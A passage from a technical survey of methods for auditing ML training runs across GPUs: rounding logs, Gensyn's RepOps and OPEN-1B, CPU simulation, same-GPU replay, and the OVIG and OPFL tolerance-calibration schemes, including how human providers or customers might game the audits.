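| Corrections per step | about 25 | about 21 |

The baseline leaves out only the rounding and the disk writes, so these times may not show the slowdown from using FP64 instead of FP32.

The auditor used fewer than one in a million of the codes it received, but nobody knows in advance which ones it will need. Packing five codes into each byte cut the log by 77%, but it is still large. For ResNet-50, the log takes 96 MB per step, or 7.5 TB over about 78,000 training steps. Saving the model's FP32 weights at every step would take no more space, since they occupy only 92 MB. For GPT-2, however, the log takes less than 1/140 of the 2.78 GB per step that Srivastava and colleagues calculate for Proof-of-Learning.

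That advantage depends on the batch size, because the log grows with the number of tokens in each step. The GPT-2 test used only 512 tokens per step. At the same rate per token, a pretraining step on 4.7 million tokens would produce a log of about 180 GB, even for a model as small as GPT-2.

Coarser rounding reduces the need for corrections. When the trainer also dropped the last five bits of each FP32 number, the auditor needed no corrections in these tests, and model quality hardly changed. Without the log, however, a single value that straddles a rounding boundary would still change every later hash.

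The method should also work with FP32 arithmetic rounded to a 16-bit format, though these experiments didn't test that. Going from FP32 to BF16 leaves 16 spare bits instead of 29, so results would straddle a rounding midpoint roughly 8,000 times as often.

Random numbers needed a separate fix. With the same seed, PyTorch generated the same numbers on five types of GPU only if the program drew at most 40,960 at once. At 40,961, one older GPU produced different numbers. The researchers avoided this by drawing the numbers in smaller blocks.

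#### Can a trainer abuse the log?

A dishonest trainer could choose rounding directions to its advantage. If $n$ results lie close enough to a midpoint, it can pick among $2^n$ models, and the auditor will reproduce whichever one it picks. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the trainer little power, because all of those models come from the declared data and settings. In their tests, the weights of models trained on different GPUs were 1.1 apart in L2 norm, while those of models trained on differently ordered data were 133 apart.

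This argument assumes that the auditor follows the log only near a midpoint, but the correction rule in the paper doesn't enforce that. When the log entry is 2, the auditor rounds up any result that lies above its nearest FP32 number, however close the two are. A trainer could therefore move nearly any layer output by one FP32 step without breaking the match. The auditor can prevent this by rejecting corrections to results that aren't close to a midpoint.

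### Fixing the order of operations

RepOps, Gensyn's library of reproducible operations, takes a different approach and makes every machine carry out the same roundings in the same order. Verde, a 2025 protocol from Gensyn researchers and colleagues, uses it to let a referee settle disagreements between parties who ran the same program. OPEN-1B is the largest demonstration so far, and Donaghy and colleagues describe the rules that the library enforces:

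- Every sum has one fixed order on all hardware.
- Multiplication and addition are always separate operations, each with its own rounding.
- Numbers too small for the normal floating-point range become zero, because Apple GPUs discard them.
- To take an average, the program multiplies by a stored reciprocal.

The last rule is needed because a CPU divides exactly and then rounds, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded reciprocal. With three significant digits, 8 ÷ 3 gives 2.67, but 8 × 0.333 gives 2.66. The general principle is that every machine copies the arithmetic of the least capable one.

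This makes training much slower. An A100 and an H100 add floating-point numbers differently inside their tensor cores, so portable code can't rely on them for floating-point sums. On one server with eight H100s, the BF16 version of RepOps was 12.2 times slower than ordinary compiled PyTorch.

Gensyn recovered part of the speed by using 8-bit integers for most of OPEN-1B's matrix multiplications. Tensor cores add integer products exactly, so the result doesn't depend on the order of addition or the type of GPU, as long as the total doesn't overflow. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in size, so a 32-bit total can hold about 131,000 of them. OPEN-1B processes 16,384 tokens at a time on each GPU, which keeps the sums for its weight gradients well within that limit.

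Reproducible results can still be inaccurate. Rounding to 8 bits gives the weight gradients a relative error of about 1%, but every machine makes the same error. By the end of training, OPEN-1B's loss had drifted about 0.2 from that of the same design trained in BF16 with PyTorch. The integer version was 6.8 times slower than PyTorch on one server and 5.2 times slower on six, where PyTorch lost more time to communication. All these figures are Gensyn's own.

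### Auditing OPEN-1B one step at a time

Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on six servers with eight H100s each, and an auditor has to reproduce the result on one machine. For most of the run, each GPU added up the gradients of six small batches in every step. Each server then added the gradients of its eight GPUs in a fixed order, and the servers combined their averages $s_0$ to $s_5$ as

$$\big[(s_0 + s_1) + (s_2 + s_3)\big] + (s_4 + s_5).$$

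The auditor's machine does the work of the 48 GPUs one after another and groups the additions as the GPUs did. It can add each gradient to a running total after computing it, so it never has to hold all 48 at once.

Gensyn published a hash for each of the 80,957 steps and a full checkpoint every 100 steps. Each hash covers the data, weights, gradients and optimizer state. Computing it took about 6 seconds per step, or 21% of the running time on six servers. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of this time by computing the hash on the GPU.

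At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on one server, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step. An auditor can replay step 101 directly from a checkpoint, but to check step 199, the auditor must first replay steps 101 through 198, which takes about a day. Replaying the full run would take about 2.4 years, and a laptop would be far slower. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many volunteers each certify a few steps. The public can then rely on the match only for the steps that someone has checked.

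The audit software supports NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs, and x86 and ARM processors. Donaghy and colleagues don't report how many steps anyone has replayed on each platform. They compared hashes whenever the run restarted from an earlier checkpoint and repeated steps, but those repeats ran on the original cluster. RepOps is proprietary, which makes it harder for outsiders to write an independent version and check the library.

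### Imitating the provider's GPU

*Hawkeye* puts the extra work on the verifier, which reproduces the tensor-core arithmetic on a CPU. The provider trains with its usual kernels at full speed and keeps no rounding log. The verifier has to know which GPU the provider used. *Hawkeye*'s simulators cover NVIDIA's Ampere, Ada Lovelace and Hopper generations.

Simulating one multiplication of two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor. A common estimate for training is six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so one step of a 7-billion-parameter model on 16,384 tokens needs as much arithmetic as about 5,000 such multiplications. Simulating that step would take nearly three days. A version that runs on GPUs could be much faster, but the paper leaves this to future work.

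The method also can't reproduce every computation. A large multiplication uses many tensor-core instructions, and the library decides how to group them. *Hawkeye* compared its simulators with the researchers' own kernels, so its tests don't show that the simulators match cuBLAS. A verifier would also need to know which kernels the provider used, and could perhaps infer this with tests like those Yang and colleagues used. The researchers have not yet built the simulators into a complete model, and attention and convolution need more reverse engineering. Atomic additions would remain a problem even then, because nothing records their order.

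### Replaying on the same type of GPU

Xia and colleagues avoid differences between GPU types by giving the verifier the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider. Both sides use deterministic kernels and train in BF16. The provider saves everything the next step depends on: the trained weights, Adam's running averages, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generators and the position in the data. It also commits to a record of every step before the verifier chooses which steps to replay.

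The system was tested on LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. With LoRA, a checkpoint for a 7-billion-parameter model takes only about 61 MB, which is small enough for the provider to save one every five steps.

The replays covered 2,100 steps in total, with 900 each on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and 300 on Qwen2.5-14B, and every bit matched. For the two smaller models, next-token prediction accuracy was within 0.011 percentage points of ordinary BF16 training.

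Deterministic kernels accounted for most of the cost, which rose with the length of the training sequences:

| Sequence length | Added time, 1.5B model | Added time, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 17% | 13% |
| 1,024 tokens | 37% | 25% |
| 2,048 tokens | 77% | 50% |

Hashing and recording added less than 1%.

Xia and colleagues also planted three deviations in a 100-step run of the 7B model: a false loss, a false update size and a skipped update. The verifier rejected each one when it replayed that step. At step 35, for example, the provider reported an update of size zero, while the replay gave 0.085. A reasonable tolerance would also have caught deviations this large, so the test shows that the replay works but not that exact matching detects more than a tolerance would.

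### Could a GPU match an MPC replay?

A GPU could in principle produce the same bits as an MPC committee, but it would have to give up floating point and train with the committee's integers. The order of addition would then stop mattering. The two sides would still have to agree on:

- the modulus and the number of fractional bits for each quantity;
- the points at which they truncate;
- a truncation rule that always gives the same answer for the same number;
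- every approximation, down to the number of squarings in an exponential and the first guess for a reciprocal.

The second point matters even in a simple sum. With 16 fractional bits, adding five copies of 0.1 × 0.3 gives 9,830 grid steps if each product is truncated before adding, and 9,831 if only the sum is truncated.

The third point rules out local and probabilistic truncation, because their rounding depends on random numbers that the GPU doesn't have. The committee would need deterministic truncation, which requires a secure comparison each time. MPC is slow even without this. Srivastava and colleagues estimate from figures for secure GPT-2 inference that one training step under MPC would take about 40 times as long as running and auditing the same step with rounding logs.

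The GPU would slow down as well, because splitting each 64-bit integer into four 16-bit pieces turns one matrix multiplication into ten. (The other six pairs of pieces affect only bits beyond the 64th.)

Range is the harder problem. Xia and colleagues considered integer fixed point because it gives the same results on CPUs and GPUs. They chose floating point instead after their trials with transformers ran into overflow and range failures. They give no figures, but a small calculation shows how such failures can happen. With 24 fractional bits, a product has 48 fractional bits before truncation, so a signed 64-bit total can only hold values up to 32,768. A normalisation layer that adds the squares of 4,096 activations, each of size 3, reaches 36,864 and overflows. With 16 fractional bits, the limit rises to about 2 billion, but the smallest gradients become zero.

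Giving each quantity its own scale, as Attrapadung and colleagues do, would ease this conflict. But the parties would have to choose the scales before training, and an unusually large activation could still overflow.

Existing integer systems do not meet the requirements for an exact match. Xia and colleagues built an integer checker that replays a training step exactly, but they tested it on a model with two layers of width 64. OPEN-1B uses integer sums at a realistic size, but it converts the results back to floating point and computes its normalisation layers and loss in FP32. An MPC committee would also have to reproduce these floating-point operations.

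The provider would also incur the overhead of fixed-point arithmetic in every run, including runs that nobody audits, and might lose accuracy, as You and colleagues did in their measurements. None of these projects has matched a GPU training step to an MPC replay bit for bit.

### Which exact method to use

| Method | Hardware for the replay | Provider's slowdown | Extra storage | Changes to training |
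|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding logs (Srivastava and colleagues) | Three NVIDIA GPU types tested | 1.2–1.4× | 20–96 MB per step in tests | Higher precision, with rounding and logging after every layer |
| RepOps (Donaghy and colleagues) | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, x86 and ARM CPUs | 5.2–6.8× with 8-bit integers, up to 12.2× in BF16 | Hashes and checkpoints | New kernels, data loader and communication |
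| Simulation (*Hawkeye*) | CPU, imitating three NVIDIA generations | None from the simulator | Checkpoints | None, if the kernels are already deterministic |
| Same-GPU replay (Xia and colleagues) | Same GPU type and software | 1.1–1.8× | About 61 MB per checkpoint with LoRA | Deterministic kernels and full state recording |

The slowdowns have different baselines, so small differences between rows mean little.

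Exact matching is the better choice when the verifier can get the same type of GPU and the same software. The provider's overhead is then moderate, and the 2,100 matching steps suggest that false rejections should be rare. However, the environment has to stay fixed, because a driver update on one side can change the bits, and an honest provider would then fail every check.

RepOps is the most complete option if the public must be able to check a model on its own hardware, but the developer must accept training that is several times slower. Rounding logs suit small fine-tuning jobs with few tokens per step, where the auditor has a different NVIDIA GPU. *Hawkeye*'s approach would suit providers who won't change their kernels, but it can't yet replay a whole model.

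All these methods, except perhaps simulation, require the provider to prepare before training starts. A verifier with different GPUs, or a committee replaying the training under MPC, still needs a tolerance to check an ordinary BF16 run.

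## Setting a tolerance across different GPUs

A verifier who can't reproduce results bit for bit can measure how much honest replays differ between GPUs and accept anything within that range. *OVIG* (Su and colleagues, June 2026, later revised) takes this approach. Before the provider starts work, the customer runs a short stretch of the declared training, replays it on many types of GPU and records the largest differences between gradients. These differences plus a safety margin form the *empirical boundary* for the audit.

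### How the calibration works

OVIG divides a training run into intervals, each one stride long. To calibrate the boundary for a given stride, the customer:

1. trains honestly for a few intervals and saves the weights at the start and end of each;
2. replays each interval from its saved starting weights on every GPU in the calibration set;
3. computes two gradients on that GPU with the same batch, one at the weights the replay reached and one at the saved final weights;
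4. finds the largest absolute and relative difference for each coordinate, over all intervals and GPUs;
5. reads off the sizes of these differences at a fixed list of percentiles;
6. multiplies every value by 3.

Step 3 computes both gradients on the same GPU and batch, so the difference would be zero if the GPU were deterministic and the replay exactly reproduced the saved weights.

Let $x'_{i,h,j}$ be coordinate $j$ of the gradient at the replayed weights, for interval $i$ on GPU $h$, and let $x^*_{i,h,j}$ be the same coordinate at the saved weights. The June version defines the largest differences as

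$$\bar{\Delta}^{\text{abs}}_j = \max_{i,h}\left|x'_{i,h,j} - x^*_{i,h,j}\right|, \qquad \bar{\Delta}^{\text{rel}}_j = \frac{\bar{\Delta}^{\text{abs}}_j}{\max_{i,h}\{|x'_{i,h,j}|,\,|x^*_{i,h,j}|\} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If $Q_p$ stands for the $p$-th percentile over all coordinates, the boundary is

$$B^{\text{abs}}(p) = 3\,Q_p\big(\bar{\Delta}^{\text{abs}}\big), \qquad B^{\text{rel}}(p) = 3\,Q_p\big(\bar{\Delta}^{\text{rel}}\big).$$

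The list has 23 percentiles: 1, 2, every multiple of 5 from 5 to 95, 98, and 100. Su and colleagues use the term *raw* boundary for the values before they are tripled. Longer replays can drift further apart, so each stride gets its own boundary.

In an audit, the verifier replays one interval on one GPU and computes the same two gradients, now using the final weights that the provider recorded. It accepts the interval only if

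$$Q_p\big(|x'_j - x^*_j|\big) \le B^{\text{abs}}(p) \quad\text{and}\quad Q_p\!\left(\frac{|x'_j - x^*_j|}{\max\{|x'_j|,|x^*_j|\}+\epsilon}\right) \le B^{\text{rel}}(p)$$

at every percentile on the list. That makes 46 conditions, and the interval fails if it breaks any one of them.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a gradient has five coordinates, and the customer calibrates with two intervals and two GPUs. All the numbers here are invented, and the differences are in millionths:

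| Replay | Coord. 1 | Coord. 2 | Coord. 3 | Coord. 4 | Coord. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval 1, GPU A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Interval 1, GPU B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Interval 2, GPU A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Interval 2, GPU B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Largest** | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The median of the bottom row is 3 and its maximum is 5. Tripling them gives limits of 9 for the median and 15 for the maximum. Three audits against these two limits might go as follows:

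| Differences found in the audit | Median | Maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 6, 12, 3 | 4 | 12 | accepted |
| 0, 0, 0, 20, 0 | 0 | 20 | rejected on the maximum |
| 10, 11, 10, 12, 10 | 10 | 12 | rejected on the median |

The accepted audit is outside the raw boundary and passes only because of the safety factor.

OVIG takes the largest difference at each coordinate and then computes the percentiles, while Yao and colleagues, in TAO, compute the percentiles of each comparison and then take the largest. In the example, no single replay has a median above 2, so TAO's order would give a raw median of 2 instead of OVIG's 3. OVIG's absolute boundary can never be tighter than one built in TAO's order from the same replays.

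This also means that every interval used in the calibration passes the absolute check. An interval can still fail the relative check, because the calibrated relative difference is computed by dividing by the largest gradient seen in any interval. Suppose coordinate 4 has a gradient of 0.001 in interval 1 and only 0.0001 in interval 2. Its calibrated relative difference is 5 millionths divided by 0.001, or 0.5%, which triples to a limit of 1.5%. In interval 2 alone, GPU B's difference of 3 millionths is 3% of the gradient, which is over that limit. If most coordinates shrank like this, as gradients tend to when the loss falls, the audit would reject an interval that was used to calibrate it.

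### Checking a sample of the coordinates

Computing the percentiles of a large gradient is slow. Su and colleagues tested a matrix of 24,903,680 weights from the language model Qwen3-4B, with one gradient coordinate per weight. Computing the percentiles took 7.348 seconds per step from all the coordinates and 0.035 seconds from a random sample of 200,000, which was about 207 times faster.

How far can the sample's percentiles stray from the true ones? Let $F_d(x)$ be the share of all $d$ coordinates whose difference is at most $x$, and let $F_n(x)$ be the same share among $n$ sampled coordinates. The Hoeffding–Serfling inequality, which covers sampling without replacement from a finite set, gives

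$$\Pr\big(|F_n(x) - F_d(x)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{1-(n-1)/d}\right).$$

Su and colleagues apply this at 23 thresholds and add up the chances of failure. With 99% confidence, all the sampled shares are then within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\left(1-\frac{n-1}{d}\right)\ln\frac{2\cdot 23}{0.01}}$$

of the true ones. For 200,000 coordinates out of 25 million, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0046, or 0.46 percentage points. The sample's median therefore lies between the 49.54th and 50.46th percentiles of the full gradient. With 100,000 coordinates, the margin is 0.65 points.

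The guarantee limits the error in rank but not in value. If the differences rise steeply around the 98th percentile, half a percentage point in rank could still mean a large change in value. The sampled and full profiles had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9994 at all 41 sample sizes tested, but cosine similarity ignores overall scale, so a profile twice as high everywhere would still score 1.

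The inequality is not useful for the 100th percentile, because a sample of 200,000 contains the largest of 24.9 million differences only 0.8% of the time. Sampling can therefore cause false rejections as well as missed changes. Suppose 50 coordinates always differ far more than the rest. A sample would miss all 50 about two-thirds of the time. If the calibration sample missed them and the audit sample included one, an honest provider would fail the audit.

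OVIG draws the audit's coordinates only after the provider has committed to its records, so that the provider can't confine its changes to coordinates nobody will check. The audit's coordinates are therefore unknown during calibration. Calibrating on all the coordinates would avoid the problem with outliers, and 7 seconds per step is acceptable for a job done once.

### How often honest steps fail

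The first version of the paper lists nine GPUs: eight from NVIDIA, including the L4, A100 and RTX 5090, and one from AMD, the Instinct MI300X. The revised set has ten. Su and colleagues trained parts of four models, calibrated on the first 100 steps and then checked the next 3,000 honest steps one at a time. They used the raw boundary, without the factor of 3. The table converts their percentages into counts:

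| Model and part checked | Steps over the absolute boundary, out of 3,000 | Steps over the relative boundary, out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, last feed-forward layer, 128 tokens | 0 | 12 |
| The same, 256 tokens | 0 | 1 |
| The same, 512 tokens | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B, last attention layer, 256 tokens | 4 | 7 |
| ResNet-152, last block | 6 | 3 |
| BERT-large, last layer | 0 | 5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (image generator), one attention matrix | 1 | 13 |

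The highest failure rate for a single boundary is 13 in 3,000, or 0.433%. A step fails if it breaks either boundary, so the combined rate for Stable Diffusion could be as high as 14 in 3,000, or 0.467%. The relative check produced more failures in six of the seven rows, possibly because of its denominator.

If the steps were independent, 13 failures in 3,000 would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.2% to 0.7%. Consecutive steps of one run share nearly the same weights, so failures may cluster and the real uncertainty is probably larger.

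The tripled boundary should do better. Su and colleagues used it in tests of deliberate manipulation that each included 800 honest steps, and the check rejected none of those steps. They also trained about a billion of Qwen3-4B's parameters, and the honest differences stayed below even the raw boundary.

### How stable the boundary is

A boundary calibrated on 100 steps is useful only if calibrating on more steps would give nearly the same boundary. Su and colleagues compared boundaries calibrated on 100, 200, 300 and 400 steps at the 30th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The largest relative drift was 7.3%, for Stable Diffusion with 100 steps. With 200 or more steps, no model's boundary drifted by more than 0.4%.

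The boundary settles quickly because the largest differences between honest replays come early. Su and colleagues attribute this to the higher loss at the start of training. A boundary set by these early differences makes false rejections less likely later in the run, but it also lets a provider who cheats late deviate more than honest replays would by then.

Early steps don't always produce the largest differences. Many training runs begin with a *warm-up*, in which the learning rate climbs from near zero. The difference in weights after a single step is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so if the rate rose tenfold after calibration, differences between honest runs could also rise about tenfold, well beyond what a safety factor of 3 allows. The customer would need to calibrate these runs on steps at the full learning rate.

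The drift figures also leave out the 98th and 100th percentiles, which are part of the acceptance rule and depend on fewer coordinates.

#### Less tidy results in the appendix

The revised paper's appendix reports further diagnostics. A *jackknife* leaves out one calibration interval at a time and records the largest resulting change in the boundary. A rolling measure computes the boundary from short windows of consecutive intervals and reports the standard deviation as a share of the full boundary. At the same three percentiles, the figures were:

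| Calibration | Largest jackknife change, absolute | Largest jackknife change, relative | Rolling variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step intervals, four models | 10% | not reported | 10–28% |
| Qwen3-4B, 200-step intervals, 10 of them | 34% | 83% | 25–27% |
| The same, 80 intervals | 23% | 55% | 15–29% |
| Qwen3-4B, 400-step intervals, 5 of them | 38% | 25% | 13–32% |
| The same, 40 intervals | 29% | 31% | 10–23% |

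The boundary from ten 200-step intervals showed no drift, yet leaving out one interval changed the relative profile by up to 83%. Both results are possible because the boundary is a maximum. If an early interval has the largest differences, later intervals never raise the boundary, but removing that early interval lowers it sharply. Low drift is therefore weak evidence that the calibration used enough data.

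The safety factor covers some of this sensitivity. For the 400-step stride, five intervals matches the amount of calibration that Su and colleagues suggest. If the customer happened to miss the most influential of the five, the absolute boundary would be 38% lower. Tripling would still put it at 1.86 times the full raw boundary. A fall of 83% would leave only 0.51 times the raw boundary after tripling, so honest intervals could fail. (Removing an interval can also raise the relative boundary, since it may lower the denominator, and the appendix doesn't give the direction of the change.)

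With one-step intervals on Qwen3-4B, the jackknife figure at the 30th percentile unexpectedly rises from 2% with 100 steps to 10% with 200. A boundary made of maxima should become less sensitive to any single step as the customer adds more steps. Different coordinate samples in the two calculations could account for the rise.

### Reusing a boundary in another set-up

The customer would save work if a boundary calibrated for one job also suited similar ones. The revised paper tests this on Qwen3-4B with one-step intervals. Each set-up used 100 steps for calibration and another 1,000 honest steps for checking. The provider used an RTX PRO 4000, and the verifier used an L4 except in the test of different GPUs.

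| What changed between calibration and check | Values | Most rejections, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers trained with LoRA | 20–35, 24–35, 28–35 | 1 |
| Maximum input length | 256, 512, 1,024 tokens | 1 |
| Verifier's GPU | L4, RTX 4090, RTX PRO 4500 | 0 |
| Dataset | NuminaMath-CoT, Alpaca | 11 |

The single rejections in the first two rows each came from one set-up whose steps failed once under every boundary, including its own, so the transfer had little to do with them.

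Changing the dataset mattered more, but only when the boundary came from NuminaMath-CoT, a set of mathematics problems with worked solutions. That boundary falsely rejected 11 of 1,000 steps (1.1%) on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The boundary calibrated on Alpaca rejected no steps on either dataset. Differences between honest runs depend on the gradients, which depend on the data, so calibrating on the declared dataset is safest.

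The GPU result is encouraging, but all three verifier GPUs are recent NVIDIA models, and two of them, the L4 and RTX 4090, belong to the same generation. The test included no AMD GPUs or older NVIDIA models, so it doesn't show whether a boundary calibrated only on NVIDIA GPUs would work for a verifier who uses AMD.

### Rare steps that a short calibration misses

OVIG's boundary is the largest difference seen in a limited set of runs, multiplied by a chosen number. No theorem guarantees that honest differences stay below it. TAO backs up its measured thresholds with a proven rounding bound for each operator, but OVIG has no such bound for the gradient after a replayed stretch of training, and one would probably be far too loose to use.

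The main risk is that an honest step will occasionally produce a much larger difference than usual. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found such steps in a related system, which trains models with *differential privacy*. This method limits the influence of any single example by capping the length of its gradient, then adding noise to the total. A GPU computes the gradients, and a protected CPU recomputes randomly chosen steps.

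On most steps, the two results were extremely close. On some workloads, a few steps differed by about ten times as much as the rest. These steps typically contained an example whose gradient was almost exactly at the maximum length, where a tiny rounding difference can noticeably change how much the software shrinks the gradient. An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had no such outliers.

Ge and colleagues point out that no single tolerance works well here, because a tight one rejects the honest outliers and a loose one lets a cheating GPU deviate further on every step. Their system repeats a suspicious step in FP64 and compares the GPU's gradient with that more accurate result. This clears honest steps where rounding in the CPU's own FP32 calculation caused most of the difference. OVIG's acceptance rule has no such recheck, though a verifier could add one by replaying a failed interval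 at higher precision or on another GPU.

OVIG's experiments didn't clip the gradient of each example, so this cause may not apply. Other branch points, such as ReLU or the choice of expert in a mixture-of-experts model, could have a similar effect. A short calibration would probably miss such outliers. If one honest step in 1,000 were an outlier, 100 calibration steps would contain none about 90% of the time, while a run of 3,000 would contain about three. Even with the factor of 3, an honest provider would still fail the check if those steps differed by ten times the largest ordinary amount.

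Ge and colleagues designed their limits to reject an honest run at most once in a thousand, but they checked most of them only on the runs used for calibration, so they don't call the results estimates of the false rejection rate. For one model, they fixed the limits in advance and tested them on a new run with a different random seed. OVIG's 3,000 later steps are a better test than reusing the calibration data, but they come from the same run as the calibration, so a new run with a different seed would be stronger evidence.

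### What the tests leave out

The published results support the boundary for fine-tuning part of a model with a simple optimizer. Several common situations are outside that range:

- **Large full-model training.** The largest test trained about a billion parameters. Apart from that run, most tests checked layers near the network's output, and the LoRA tests covered only the last 16 of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers. Differences in earlier layers may be larger, because their gradients pass through more of the backward computation.
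- **Optimizers with memory.** All the tests used plain gradient descent without momentum. Adam can enlarge small gradient differences much more, and the audit would also have to cover its running averages.
- **Other precisions and software.** The declared precision appears to have been FP32. BF16 rounds about 65,000 times as coarsely, so a BF16 run would need a new and probably much wider boundary. The tests in the June version also used a single model of host CPU.
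- **Training spread over many GPUs.** The published calibration doesn't vary the number of GPUs or the way they combine their gradients.

Ge and colleagues recalibrate whenever the GPU family or the trusted CPU software changes. When the GPU software changes, they repeat the honest measurements and recalibrate only if the new differences fall outside the old range. The same policy would make sense for OVIG. Replaying inside MPC is an even larger change, and Su and colleagues calibrate a separate boundary for it in *OPFL*.

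### Why the calibration must be honest

OVIG assumes that whoever sets the boundary does so honestly and publishes it before the provider starts. Because the boundary is a maximum, one bad replay on one GPU can raise it for everyone. A provider who controlled the calibration could skip part of a batch in a single interval, and the audit would accept differences of that size throughout the run.

An innocent mistake would have the same effect. If one of ten GPUs multiplied in TF32 while the others used full FP32, it would round its inputs about 8,000 times as coarsely, and its differences from the others would set the boundary at nearly every percentile.

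The customer can also cheat. A provider that fails an audit loses its payment, so a customer who wanted free work could calibrate the boundary on several identical GPUs. Replays on those GPUs would agree almost perfectly, so the boundary would be close to zero and an honest provider with different hardware would fail the audit. Providers should therefore test the boundary on their own GPUs before accepting a job.

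To make this possible, Su and colleagues say that the calibration data, list of GPUs, scripts and resulting boundary should be public, and they allow the customer to hand the work to an independent party. But anyone who repeats the calibration on other machines will get slightly different numbers, for the same reasons that the audit needs a tolerance. Judging by the jackknife results, two honest calibrations could easily differ by 10% for one-step intervals and by 30% or more for long ones. A dishonest calibrator could therefore loosen the boundary by about that much without arousing suspicion, but not by a factor of a hundred.

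## Setting a tolerance between GPU training and an MPC replay

OVIG's committee sees the training data, which federated learning doesn't allow. *OPFL*, which Su and colleagues released in September 2026, moves the replay into MPC and calibrates a boundary for the difference between the client's GPU results and the committee's integer results.

### How an audit works

In each round, the server sends its current weights to the selected clients. Each client computes one gradient on one private batch and returns it, and the server combines the gradients. The procedure around this is:

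1. Before training, the verifier calibrates the boundary and publishes it with the training rules. Each client locks a deposit, hashes every training batch together with a fresh random number, and publishes the Merkle root.
2. After computing a gradient, the client publishes a hash of it, again with a random number, and sends the committee secret shares of the gradient.
3. The committee recomputes that hash inside MPC for every gradient and discards any that don't match.
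4. The protocol then picks clients and rounds at random. A client picked for an audit also shares the batch it used in that round. The committee checks the batch against the Merkle root and computes its gradient in MPC.
5. The committee compares the two gradients, still inside MPC, and reveals only whether the client passed. A client who fails pays a penalty, and its gradient stays out of the model.

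The random numbers stop outsiders from guessing a batch and confirming the guess by hashing it. The committee also sends the server the same shares it checked, so a client can't have one gradient audited and contribute a different one.

Each replay covers a single step from weights the server supplied, so differences don't build up across steps as they can in an OVIG interval. The comparison stops at the gradient, so the committee doesn't have to reproduce Adam's square roots in fixed point.

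### The acceptance rule

To calibrate, the verifier runs the same honest steps on a GPU and in MPC. At each step $s$, it reads the coordinate differences $|G^{\text{GPU}}_j - G^{\text{MPC}}_j|$ at 21 percentiles from the 2nd to the 98th, and also records the largest one. The limits are

$$B_p = \alpha\,\max_s Q_s(p), \qquad B_\infty = \alpha_\infty\,\max_s \max_j \left|G^{\text{GPU}}_{s,j} - G^{\text{MPC}}_{s,j}\right|,$$

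where $Q_s(p)$ is the $p$-th percentile at step $s$ and the $\alpha$s are safety factors. The first formula applies separately to absolute and relative differences. An audit therefore has 43 conditions, and the client must meet all of them.

The percentile profile stops at the 98th, so in a network with 431,000 weights only $B_\infty$ restricts the 8,620 largest differences.

Su and colleagues use a safety factor of 3 throughout for the image classifier LeNet and 4 throughout for the language model Qwen3. For BERT, they use 3 for the profiles and 6 for the largest difference. They give no rule for choosing these values. If they adjusted the factors after seeing honest steps fail, the reported false rejection rates would be misleadingly low.

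The verifier can't calibrate on a client's private data, so every OPFL boundary has to work on data that wasn't used to set it. A hospital with unusual patients could have higher losses than the calibration data, and so larger gradients and larger numerical differences. It would then face more false rejections than other clients. OVIG avoids this problem because the customer can calibrate on the declared dataset.

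### The experiments

*SecretFlow-SPU* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes SPU, the MPC software that Su and colleagues used in their experiments. SPU compiles ordinary machine-learning programs into MPC operations on fixed-point numbers, with a configurable number of fractional bits. Su and colleagues ran it with three parties and passive security. They don't report the number of fractional bits, the modulus or the truncation method, so readers can't work out the size of the rounding step from their paper.

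| Model | Weights | What was trained | Optimizer | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 431,000 | everything | SGD with momentum | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST |
| BERT-Base | 110 million | LoRA on the last two layers | AdamW | SST-2, CoLA |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | LoRA on the last two layers | SGD | Alpaca, Dolly |

The client's GPU was an RTX 4090, and an RTX A4500 was used to test other hardware. That test is easier to pass here than it would be in OVIG, because fixed-point error probably makes up most of the gap between the GPU training and the MPC replay, so changing the GPU should barely affect it.

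### How much calibration it takes

For BERT, Su and colleagues calibrated on SST-2 film reviews, with one example per batch and 32 tokens per example. They then froze the boundary and tested it in four settings. The table gives the share of honest steps that the check rejected:

| Calibration steps | SST-2, 32 tokens | SST-2, 64 tokens | CoLA, 32 tokens | RTX A4500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.33% | 32.40% | 0.10% | 2.00% |
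| 50 | 0% | 4.10% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 to 500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

They settled on 100 steps, which also gave no false rejections in their tests of LeNet and Qwen3.

Each limit is a maximum over the calibration steps, so adding steps can only loosen it. The drop from 4.1% to zero therefore means that some honest differences in steps 51 to 100 were larger than any in the first 50. In OVIG's experiments, by contrast, the largest differences came at the start.

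LoRA may explain this, because one of the two small matrices it trains for each layer normally starts at zero. The gradient for the other matrix is then exactly zero on the first step and grows afterward, so measurements from the earliest steps understate the gap.

The 64-token results suggest that longer inputs widen the gap, which fits with rounding errors adding up over more tokens. A boundary calibrated on 32-token inputs also covered the 64-token inputs, but the experiments don't show whether it would cover 512-token inputs or a batch of 128 examples.

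The false-rejection rates of zero are also imprecise. In the manipulation tests, each model's run had 2,000 steps, and the check rejected none of the 1,600 honest ones. If the steps were independent, the true false-rejection rate could still be nearly 0.2%.

### What "structured" and "bounded" mean

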